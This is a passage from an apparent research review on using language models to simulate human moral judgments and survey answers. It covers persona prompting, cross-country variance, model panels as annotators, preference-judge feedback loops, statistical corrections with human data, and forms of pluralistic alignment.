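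An estimate that is too even, like the even answers of base models, will look accurate wherever people are evenly divided. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among the 66 countries and regions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers to the survey are spread almost equally over the options, so the match needn't reflect any knowledge of Mongolia. SimBench scores estimates against equal shares, and doing this separately for each country would reveal such matches.

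A model's estimate and its own answer can also point in different directions. On 37% of the questions, the answer that the model estimated would be most popular in a country differed from the answer it was most likely to give as a typical person from that country. Liu and colleagues combined the two by taking a weighted average:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{token}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

Suppose a model's token probabilities give No 98%, but the model estimates that only 40% of people would say No. A weight $w$ of just over 0.17 on the token probabilities is enough to make No the most likely answer in the average. Across six models and three sets of questions, the combined distribution had the same top answer as the token probabilities 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. Its entropy (0.73) was almost the same as that of people's answers (0.75).

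The combination had a more realistic spread but matched people's answers less well overall, with its total variation distance from them rising from 0.288 to 0.338. It is useful for describing what a model would do while keeping a realistic spread. The original percentages are better if the only goal is to predict people's answers.

### Giving the model a persona

To test persona prompting, Dillion and colleagues took 500 real survey participants from each of the 32 countries and gave Llama-3.3-70B a short description of each person's sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The model answered the 36 family-values items as each participant. This produced 576,000 answers, of which 547,419 could be compared with the participant's real answer.

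The simulated and real answers correlated at 0.28. Even this overstates how well the model predicted differences between individuals, because the figure pools all questions and countries. A model can produce some of this correlation simply by predicting that most people agree with one statement and disagree with another. Measuring whether the descriptions helped would require comparing people from the same country on the same question.

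The published figures also make it possible to compare persona prompting with a very simple guess. The slope for predicting real answers from simulated ones was 0.37. Dividing the correlation by this slope gives $s$ = 0.76, the standard deviation of the simulated answers as a fraction of the real one. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real answers and $r$ is the correlation, the mean squared error is

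$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2(1 + s^2 - 2rs) + \text{bias}^2$$

The model's error was 1.84 and its bias was −0.23, so $\sigma^2$ is about 1.56. Guessing the overall average of 2.86 for every person and question would have given a mean squared error of 1.56, lower than the model's. This agrees with Binz and colleagues' finding that personal details made almost no difference to predictions on Psych-201.

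Persona prompting predicted whole populations better than repeated sampling, with a distance of 0.37 compared with 0.55. But asking the model for proportions reduced the distance to 0.24, with far fewer prompts.

One reason for the shortfall is that the pooled answers from personas contain differences between groups but very little of the disagreement within them. Two Polish women of the same age, religion and education may disagree about whether mothers of small children should work. If their personas are identical, the model receives the same prompt for both and will usually give the same answer.

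Liu and colleagues compared the spread of people's answers with that of six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which answered as members of American political and demographic groups or of 26 countries. The normalized entropy within a group averaged 0.75 for people and 0.32 for the models' token probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, those values correspond to splits of 79/21 and 94/6. When the models stated percentages for the same groups, the entropy averaged 0.85, which corresponds to a 72/28 split.

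The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. For countries, the model was asked for the answer of "a typical respondent", and a model that follows this instruction should give the group's most common answer every time. This explanation doesn't apply to Dillion and colleagues' results, because they asked for a randomly selected participant, and the matches were still poor.

Personas can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Meister and colleagues found that models portrayed Democrats as keener readers than Republicans, to an extent that the human answers didn't support. When the models were told to answer as Democrats, 25% of their answers about reading a given book were "very likely" and 13% were "very unlikely", compared with 12% and 33% of real Democrats' answers. Showing the models how the same group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced the error. Persona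 prompting also depends on steerability, and Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided post-training can largely remove it.

### Differences between countries

Countries differ widely on some moral questions, and several researchers have tested whether models reproduce those differences. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) used 19 topics from the World Values Survey in 55 countries and eight topics from a 2013 Pew survey in 39 countries. They averaged each country's human answers on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable).

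For models, they compared the log-probabilities of pairs of sentences such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". The gap between the two, averaged over five pairs of moral terms and two sentence forms, gave the model's score for that country and topic. They then calculated how much the scores varied between countries:

| | World Values Survey topics | Pew topics |
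|---|---|---|
| Variance between countries, people | 0.075 | 0.138 |
| Variance between countries, five models | 0.004–0.021 | 0.006–0.032 |

The gap was especially wide on homosexuality. In the World Values Survey, the variance between countries was 0.209, while the models' variances ranged from 0.002 to 0.018.

The exact sizes of these gaps mean little, because a difference in log-probability isn't a survey answer and its variance depends on how the researchers scale it. Mohammadi and colleagues also replaced missing answers in the World Values Survey with zero before averaging, although the scale ran from 1 to 10. If everyone who answered chose 5 but 10% of participants didn't answer, the country's average would fall to 4.5. Countries where many people decline to answer questions about sex would therefore look stricter than they are, which could make countries seem to differ more than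 they do.

Correlations, which don't depend on the scale, also suggest that the models captured little of these differences. On the World Values Survey topics, the models' scores did not vary more on the issues where countries differed more. All five correlations were slightly negative, from −0.04 to −0.20. On the eight Pew topics, two models had correlations of about 0.6, but neither was statistically significant with so few topics.

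These results provide little evidence about post-training. Three of the five models, GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and OPT-125M, are base models from 2019 and 2022. The paper lists both BLOOM, a base model, and BLOOMZ, its fine-tuned version, but reports a single result under the name BLOOM. It doesn't specify whether its small Qwen model was a base model or an assistant. None of the five models has more than 774 million parameters.

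The low variance in the base models probably reflects a lack of knowledge. In a related study, Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, found that GPT-2's scores had almost no correlation with the survey averages. A model that can't tell countries apart will give them similar scores with or without assistant training.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found much higher correlations with the same two surveys for larger assistants such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. But a model can correlate highly with the surveys and still greatly understate the differences between countries. If it placed every country at a tenth of its true distance from the world average, the correlation would be perfect and the variance would be a hundred times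 too small. Whether current models still understate these differences is therefore an open question. Researchers could answer it by asking models to state a distribution for each country and comparing the variances.

### Small groups and rare views

Accuracy varies even between large countries with good surveys. GPT-4.1's mean squared error in predicting average answers about family values was 0.25 for the United States and 0.84 for Japan. For smaller groups, such as a religious minority within one country, a model has less text to learn from and researchers have fewer answers to check its predictions against. Meister and colleagues found that examples of a group's earlier answers improved the predictions of all but one of the models they tested, but researchers often have no survey of the group to take examples from.

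A low average distance doesn't show that a model represents rare views accurately, because rare views hardly affect the usual measures. If 2% of people hold a view and a model leaves it out, the total variation distance rises by at most 0.02. A model can also make the opposite error by stating percentages that are too even, which makes a fringe position look like a sizable minority.

### Knowing when an estimate is wrong

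Models can partly predict which questions divide people. The standard deviations that GPT-5 predicted for the moral scenarios correlated at 0.53 with the real ones, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.32 for GPT-3.5. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) tested an indirect signal by comparing how four models' answers varied across prompts with how six experts disagreed about the values expressed in 12 interviews. The best rank correlation was 0.46.

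Some of what looks like moral disagreement is confusion. Dillion and colleagues also tested scenarios from an earlier study by Schröder and colleagues, including one in which someone "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People found the reworded scenarios from that study more confusing than the others, and their ratings varied more, with an average standard deviation of 1.66, against about 1.3 for the originals. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of confusion. Researchers could use such predictions to remove unclear questions before measuring disagreement.

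Models are much worse at recognizing their own errors. On the moral scenarios, GPT-5's confidence was almost uncorrelated with its error in predicting the average rating (−0.02). GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident when its error was larger. This test was somewhat unfair because the prompt asked for the model's confidence in its own moral rating, not in a prediction about people.

The family-values prompts did ask how confident the model was in its prediction, but the results were still inconsistent. With all countries combined, higher confidence went with larger errors for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.35) and smaller errors for Llama (−0.39). Confidence was lower on scenarios where people disagreed more, so it may be a useful sign of human disagreement, but researchers can't use it to decide which estimates to trust.

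### Prediction or recall

The average ratings for the 72 older moral scenarios may also have been in a model's training data, because those scenarios come from published studies. GPT-5's stated proportions had a total variation distance of 0.31 on the new scenarios and an implied distance of about 0.23 on the older ones. Repeated sampling did no better on the older scenarios (about 0.55) than on the new ones (0.53). Recall of the published ratings would produce this pattern, but the new scenarios may instead be harder to predict.

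The models are less likely to have seen the family-values data, which were published in August 2025, after both models had finished training. Still, this was the fifth round of the survey, and attitudes to marriage and work usually change slowly, so a model that had memorized earlier rounds could do well without being able to predict answers to a new question. Relying on earlier rounds is reasonable for updating an old survey, but it won't help with a moral issue that nobody has asked about.

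## Language models in place of human raters

According to *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* by the polling firm Verasight, only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans respond to a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Verasight also reports that Gallup and other pollsters have begun researching simulated respondents.

The argument for replacing human raters with a language model assumes that models match people's average judgments and that the task needs only those averages. People apply this argument to answering surveys, acting as subjects in experiments, labeling contested content, and comparing pairs of answers to provide preferences for training other models.

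### The debate over substitution

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) cited evidence that GPT models make human-like judgments in several domains. They considered when such models might replace human participants in psychology, and made a qualified case for using them. Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to simulate people of different backgrounds, based their case on "algorithmic fidelity", which Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, explains as the degree to which simulated answers correspond to real data.

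In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2024), Harding and colleagues replied to the 2023 article, arguing that human subjects are "in various ways indispensable" to moral psychology. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* identifies mistakes in the case for replacement, including treating a model as the average human and taking a match between a model's answers and people's as an explanation of why people answer as they do. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) adds practical obstacles, noting that models at the time most readily simulated liberal, highly educated and high-income people and struggled to simulate older, religious or widowed people.

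The two sides have since moved closer. In their 2026 study of moral scenarios, Dillion and colleagues accept that a model's repeated answers are much less diverse than people's, and ask models to estimate human answers instead. Few people now argue that a thousand runs of a model are equivalent to a thousand participants. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much human data researchers need before they can trust a model's estimates.

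### Do models match the average?

Language models' answers are often close to people's on surveys of the general public. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate its feelings toward 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Study. But in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff compared 2,000 American adults with a matched synthetic sample and found that the synthetic answers failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and non-political questions. Verasight, which published that report, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result.

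*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on using language models in place of people in experiments. In the largest comparison it cites, of 156 studies in psychology and management, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the rate fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Models also produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that had not been significant in people.

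Models also predict majority labels well. The three commercial models that Machidon and colleagues tested matched the majority of human annotators on 88% to 89% of moral cases, and on 82% to 88% of those about justice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models voting together on preferences chose the intended answer in 92.7% of 1,000 comparisons. Those comparisons had known correct choices, which contested moral questions lack.

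The first premise is therefore roughly true for familiar questions about large populations. But a model can match the overall average and be wrong about groups within the population. If two parties are equally large, and a model's predictions are 0.2 points too high for one party's supporters and 0.2 too low for the other's, the overall average is exactly right but the difference between the parties is off by 0.4. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was biased by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

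Asking people whether a model represents them accurately is a poor check. Fell worked with 12 British participants to design agents to express their preferences about household energy. Most participants came to think their agents represented them well. But a separate survey then showed mixed agreement between the agents' answers and the participants' own, and the agents' answers were more uniform and decisive.

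### When the average is enough

The second premise depends on the job:

| Use | What an average can supply | What also depends on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | Average approval of an act | Share of people in each camp, margin of error |
| Experimental subjects | Direction of an effect | Standardized effect size, statistical significance |
| Annotators of contested content | Majority label | Which items divide people, how the minority labels them |
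| Judges of training preferences | More popular answer | Size of the majority, which sets the gap in reward |

A researcher who wants only an average still needs the spread of the ratings to know how precise that average is. Suppose 100 people rate an act on a nine-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the population's, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, so here it is 2/10, or 0.2. If a model's 100 ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, their standard error is 0.03.

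Now suppose that the true average is 1.0, that the human sample happens to hit it exactly, and that the model's average is off by 0.5:

| | 100 people | 100 model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Average rating | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.61 to 1.39 | 1.44 to 1.56 |

The model's interval is less than a sixth as wide and excludes the true value by a large margin. With 10,000 runs, the standard error would shrink to 0.003 but the average would be just as wrong, because more runs only give a more precise estimate of the model's own average. An error of 0.5 is realistic, since GPT-4.1's predictions of average answers about family values had a typical error of about 0.5 points for the United States and 0.9 for Japan.

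A biased estimate can still be useful if the bias is small. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the average from a sample of 16 people has a standard error of 0.5, so a model that is off by 0.5 is about as accurate as 16 people. A model that is off by 0.1 is about as accurate as 400 people. The savings from using the second model could be large, but researchers can't tell which model they have without asking some people.

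### Inflated effects in experiments

Cohen's d divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation, so a model's low variance inflates it. If a change to a scenario raises both average ratings by 0.4, d is 0.4/2 = 0.2 for the people in the example and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for the model. By convention, the first is a small effect and the second is very large. In an extreme case, Park and colleagues found a d of 9.25 for text-davinci-003 and 0.78 for people in the same study.

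Researchers who use a model's inflated effect sizes to plan a human study would recruit too few people. An experiment needs about 10 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.33, and almost 400 per group for an effect of 0.2. If the real effect is 0.2, a researcher who relied on the model's estimate and recruited 10 per group would have about a 7% chance of detecting it.

Low variance also makes trivial differences statistically significant. Suppose a quirk of wording moves the model's average rating by 0.1. With 100 runs per version, that is 2.4 standard errors, which is enough for significance. The same difference between two groups of 100 people would be about a third of a standard error. This may be one reason why so many effects appear in model responses but not in human samples.

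Reporting the raw difference in scale points, or dividing it by a standard deviation from human data, removes the inflation caused by low variance. Some inflation remains, because the large comparisons that Hullman and colleagues review also found that models overestimate human effects. If a model doubled the raw difference in the example to 0.8, its d would be 2.67, more than 13 times the human d.

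### Labels for contested content

Annotators decide, for example, whether a comment is offensive or an excuse is reasonable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares models with human coders in 14 studies and provides some of the most favorable evidence for using models in this job. On texts that divided people, the models agreed with people much less and disagreed more with one another. Much of the disagreement between models and people may therefore come from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than model errors. Researchers could also use disagreement among models to choose which texts people should read.

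That method would miss many contested items. Kohli had nine models judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had also judged each pair. The spread of the models' answers had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the spread of people's. When all nine models agreed, they differed from the human majority 9.1% of the time.

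Statistical tests of whether a model can replace human annotators can also hide minority views. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes such a test and simulates a pool of annotators split into a larger and a smaller group with different perspectives. A model that follows the larger group usually passes, but one that follows the smaller group rarely does when the larger group dominates the pool. A pass therefore shows that a model labels items as most annotators do. *AltRA-Test* recommends a separate version of the test for researchers who want each perspective represented.

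The test also becomes too easy when people disagree a lot, because the margin allowed to the model grows with human disagreement. In the simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the index of human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above. The recommended minimum for the index is 0.2. Some moral questions will fall below that minimum, and a single label loses the most information on those questions.

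An October 2026 study shows how models can pass as individual annotators and still be a poor replacement for a group of them. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked two human raters and three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, why students had made mistakes in 100 excerpts from math tutoring. The human raters settled their differences to produce a reference set. These are the agreement scores, corrected for chance:

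| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people, before discussion | 0.588 |
| Each model and the human reference | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority vote of the models and the human reference | 0.568 |
| Pairs of models | 0.755 to 0.781 |

Each model agreed with the human reference about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But the models made many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote didn't help. They tended to label a student as having misunderstood a concept, even when the recording cut off before the answer. People marked 21% of the excerpts as impossible to diagnose, compared with 9% to 10% for the models. Moral labeling may differ, but this tendency not to withhold judgment resembles the models' tendency not to flip a coin in the kidney experiments.

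### How many raters a panel of models is worth

Researchers often combine several models in the hope that their errors will cancel out. This works only to the extent that the errors are unrelated. If $n$ raters have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two raters, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

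Independent raters would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. For ten models, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 |

As a panel grows, the effective number of independent raters approaches $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.8 even a thousand models would be equivalent to only about 1.25 independent raters.

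Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated among the nine models that judged pairs of sentences, counting every departure from the human majority as an error. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent raters, and a larger panel of similar models would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, because the correlation was only 0.047 higher for models from the same family. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the equivalent number of independent raters to 1.94.

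People's errors correlate too, since many people depart from the majority on the same ambiguous items. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on the three sets of questions that Kohli used. This range is a fairer benchmark for the models than ten, and they reached only about half of it.

It makes little sense to count every minority answer to a moral question as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, instead measured how closely the split in a panel's answers matched the split in human answers on the same kinds of sentence pairs. A panel of 32 models matched the human split about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would. Extrapolating the same pattern to an unlimited number of models raised this to only 2.4 to 4.0 people.

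A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent votes is small. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Kohli, however, found that the best single model did about as well as the panel or better on every task.

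*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to repeated runs of one model. For example, a model might recommend each of two actions equally often across many scenarios but make its usual choice for a given scenario in 91% of runs. The correlation between its runs would then be about 0.67, so 20 runs per scenario would give about as much information as 1.5 independent answers.

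### Model judges and the next model's training

Developers can use a model instead of human raters to choose the better of two answers, and then train another model on those choices. The size of the majority sets the gap between the two answers' rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap is 0.405 when 60% of human raters prefer Yes, and 3.89 when the comparisons come from a model that splits 98/2 in favor of Yes. For a base model that splits 60/40, training at $\beta = 1$ would raise the share of Yes answers to 69% with the human preferences and to 98.7% with the model's.

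The effect can build up if each model judges the answers on which developers train the next one. Suppose that people supply the preferences only for the first model, that every new model starts from a base model with a 60/40 split, and that each judge prefers Yes as often as it would answer Yes itself. If $L_k$ is the logarithm of the odds of Yes in the $k$th model, then

$$L_k = \ln 1.5 + \beta L_{k-1}, \qquad L_0 = \ln 1.5$$

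where $L_0$ describes the human raters. The share of Yes answers develops as follows:

| Model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, trained on human preferences | 64.8% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| Second, trained on the first model's | 67.0% | 77.1% | 94.5% |
| Third | 68.1% | 83.5% | 99.8% |
| Fifth | 69.0% | 91.9% | over 99.9% |

The majority answer's share levels off when $\beta$ is below 1, and never passes 69.2% at $\beta = 0.5$. When $\beta$ is 1 or higher, the minority answer keeps shrinking. If people supplied the preferences every time, every model would stay at the percentages in the first row. The later losses therefore come from replacing the human raters, even though no one changed their mind and every judge prefers the same answer as the human majority.

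In real training, developers can tell a judge to reward replies that present several views, so that its preferences no longer depend on its own opinion. They can also ask a judge what share of people would prefer each answer and draw labels in those proportions. If the estimate were accurate, that would bring the gap back to about 0.405, although strong training would still make a 60/40 split more lopsided. Using several judges is less promising. When Kohli had the nine models choose between pairs of answers, the correlation between their errors was 0.44, and the panel was equivalent to only 1.99 independent judges.

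*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that preference datasets contain inherently subjective judgments and should preserve disagreement. Its suggestions include recruiting varied annotators and studying cases where people have no preference between two answers. It also warns that paired comparisons tend to favor assertive answers. A developer who keeps only the winner of each comparison loses the information about disagreement and lack of preference, whether the rater is a person or a model, but human labels at least contain it to begin with.

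### Correcting a model with human answers

A researcher who wants to use a model's answers without any human data needs more than a good match on earlier questions. Hullman and colleagues summarize two conditions from work by Ludwig and colleagues. The questions of interest must not have been in the model's training data, since a model may reproduce published results and then do worse on new questions. Replacing human answers with the model's must also not change the population averages that the analysis depends on. Hullman and colleagues note that a researcher who could be confident of the second condition would no longer need the simulation.

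The alternative is to ask a smaller number of people and use their answers to correct the model. In prediction-powered inference, $n$ people answer a question, and the model predicts the answers of the same people and of $N$ others from the same population. The estimated average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\big(\bar f_n - \bar f_N\big)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average human answer, $\bar f_n$ is the model's average prediction for the same people, $\bar f_N$ is its average prediction for the others, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the predictions get.

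Suppose 100 people give an average rating of 1.0. The model predicts an average of 1.6 for them and 1.5 for 10,000 others. According to these predictions, the 100 people happen to be 0.1 points more approving than the population, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate falls to 0.9. The model's predictions are about 0.6 points too high, but this bias affects both averages and cancels out. The method works only if the 100 people are a random sample of the population, or if the researcher can reweight them to resemble one.

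With the best choice of $\lambda$, the estimate is as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

people, where $r$ is the correlation between predicted and actual answers. If $r$ is 0.35, predictions for 10,000 others make 100 people worth about 114. Doubling the value of the human sample would take a correlation of about 0.7.

The gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. In another study, which used 100 human responses as its reference, the gain was up to 14%.

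Uniform answers limit these gains. If a model predicts the same answer to a dilemma for everyone, $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ are equal, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the average of the human answers, no matter how often one runs the model. The model can improve the estimate only if its predictions track real differences between people or between questions. However, the correction removes the model's bias against minority views. If $Y$ is 1 for people who call pushing permissible and 0 for everyone else, the method estimates the share who hold that view without bias, even if the model underestimates it.

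*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) extends such corrections to labels with no single right answer. The researchers choose human annotators to cover the range of viewpoints and estimate a separate result for each perspective.

These corrections are reliable on average over many samples, but any single estimate can still be off, especially with few participants. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human answers to measure the model's bias might be just as satisfied with those answers alone. With a gain of 13%, the answer will often be yes, unless extra participants are very expensive.

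### Pilot studies and questions with broad agreement

Using language models to plan research is easier to defend than using them as a source of data. A researcher can use a model to find confusing questions, test the order of a questionnaire or compare many possible designs, and then run the chosen study on people. An error in planning wastes some effort but doesn't enter the results. Even so, Hullman and colleagues warn that models are least reliable on small effects, which are common in social science. In one set of simulated experiments, a model predicted the correct direction for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

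Substitution is also reasonable where people broadly agree and a sample of human answers confirms that the model agrees with them. The majority label then loses little information, because there is little disagreement to record. Checking for consensus takes fairly few people. If 30 randomly chosen people all give the same answer, a researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the population would give another. Researchers also need to check the model, because even strong models sometimes went against a clear human majority in the study of everyday advice.

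*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for cases where only an average matters. Researchers first calibrate the model on human answers and then run an equivalence test. To pass, the confidence interval for the difference between the model and people must lie within a margin fixed in advance. Researchers may use the model's estimates only if it passes, and only for averages, not for individual answers or their distribution.

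For a single contested question, this test can cost more than the survey it was meant to replace. With a human standard deviation of 2 and a margin of 0.25 points, a model could never pass with a sample of 100 people, because the usual 90% interval would extend 0.33 points to either side. Even a model with no error would need about 550 human answers for an 80% chance of passing. The test makes more economic sense when one round of human answers can validate a model for many new questions, provided those questions resemble the ones tested.

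## Whether a model should reproduce human disagreement

Low diversity is a fault in a model used to simulate people. If people split 60/40 on a dilemma and the model splits 98/2, the simulation is wrong. A model that gives advice doesn't necessarily need to match that split, just as a doctor isn't expected to recommend surgery to four patients in ten because four doctors in ten would recommend it. Taubenfeld and colleagues found such uniform advice on everyday dilemmas, but they explicitly don't argue that an assistant should draw its advice from the range of human opinion. They consider it an open question how an assistant should ideally behave when people disagree.

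### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can reflect differing views. Suppose a woman learns that a close friend's husband is having an affair, and asks an assistant whether to tell her friend. Suppose 60% of people would say yes and 40% no.

An assistant with Overton pluralism presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. If a user asked whether to tell a friend that her partner seems to be cheating, the reply would explain why many people would tell her (she would want to know) and why many wouldn't (the user may be mistaken,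 or the couple may already be dealing with it). If a thousand users received this same reply word for word, the replies would have no diversity by any measure of spread, but every user would see both views.

An assistant with steerable pluralism answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user names. If the woman says that honesty matters most to her, the assistant advises her to speak up. If she asks what someone who puts privacy first would do, it advises her to stay out of it. Some perspectives don't settle the question, because people of the same country or religion may disagree.

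An assistant with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It would tell about 600 of the thousand users to speak up and 400 to keep quiet. Each answer would present only one side, and a user who asked twice would get opposite advice 48% of the time.

According to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), these forms also require different evidence:

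| Form | What a thousand users receive | What researchers have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | The same reply, with both views | Whether it covers the views that people hold or could defend |
| Steerable | The advice that fits each user's perspective | Whether the advice is faithful to that perspective |
| Distributional | 600 replies for telling, 400 against | Whether the shares match those of a specified human sample |

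Sorensen and colleagues recommend Overton pluralism for giving advice and distributional pluralism for simulating populations. Under Overton pluralism, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and an assistant that presents a fringe view beside a common one can create a false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but models tend to overstate how evenly people divide. Steerable pluralism requires deciding which perspectives to allow, and it can reduce a group to a stereotype. Distributional pluralism requires choosing a population to match, and the right choice is far from obvious for an assistant with users all over the world.

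Overton pluralism is also impossible when a system has to choose a single action. A program that ranks patients for a kidney can list the arguments for each patient, but only one patient can receive the kidney.

### The case for one consistent answer

One argument for consistency is that similar cases deserve similar treatment. Suppose two employees commit the same minor offense, and their company asks an assistant about each case separately. If the assistant picks its advice at random in proportion to the views of a population that splits 60/40 between a warning and dismissal, it will recommend different treatment for the two employees 48% of the time, with no reason the company could give the dismissed employee for the difference.

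This argument is strong for decisions about other people but weaker for personal advice. Two users who ask about a friend's affair may describe the same facts but have different values, so their cases may differ in a way that matters. Uniform answers also don't guarantee equal treatment. In the kidney experiments, some models chose a different patient when only the order of the descriptions changed.

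Users also value consistent output, according to research cited by Taubenfeld and colleagues, and someone about to act on advice has good reason to want a model that wouldn't give the opposite advice an hour later. Shared standards help people work together, too. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) mostly warn against uniformity, but they accept that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder.

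The remaining argument is that some human variation isn't worth copying. People sometimes answer the same hard question differently when asked again, as the repeated kidney choices showed, and a model that matched the overall split would reproduce that inconsistency along with the sincere disagreement. It would also reproduce prejudice. If 10% of a population would refuse to rent a flat to a family because of its religion, a model matched to that population would advise one landlord in ten to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers.

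All these arguments are objections to drawing advice at random, but not to giving everyone the same balanced reply, which is consistent and can leave prejudice out. Giving a single verdict on a question that divides people requires a further reason, such as evidence that the verdict is correct or that users need a firm recommendation. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default when the assistant knows nothing about the user, but only if the user can override it, and one-sided post-training can make that harder.

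### The case against a single answer

Taubenfeld and colleagues worry that an assistant with millions of users can push them all in the same direction, whereas an individual who always gives the same advice influences a small circle of people. They add that switching assistants is unlikely to help because models from different companies tend to agree.

Uniformity also makes it harder to get a different answer by asking someone else. Suppose 60% of officials would reject a request for compassionate leave, and an employee can ask three of them in turn. If they decide independently, all three will reject it 22% of the time. If each follows a separate run of a model that recommends rejection in 98% of its runs, all three will reject it 94% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues cite Bommasani and colleagues (2021), who found that such "algorithmic monocultures" increase unfairness when many decision-makers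 rely on them.

Sourati and colleagues base another objection on the philosopher John Stuart Mill's claim that people come to understand a subject only by hearing what people of every opinion say about it. On this view, the majority also loses when minority views disappear, because it no longer has to answer them. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, similarly argues that the loss harms minorities first and leaves everyone else worse off. Neither paper measures what happens to people's moral judgments.

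Mill's argument supports Overton pluralism much better than distributional pluralism. With distributional pluralism, 40% of the users who ask about the affair get only the minority answer and the other 60% get only the majority answer, whereas a balanced reply gives everyone the arguments for both.

### Whether advice makes users' views more alike

The worry about influencing millions of people in the same direction assumes that users follow moral advice. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) report a May 2023 experiment on the footbridge dilemma. The 1,269 American participants read advice that ChatGPT had given in December 2022, for or against pushing the man. Among participants who received an argument with the advice and knew that it came from ChatGPT, 70% of those advised to push the man approved of pushing him,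 compared with 27% of those advised not to.

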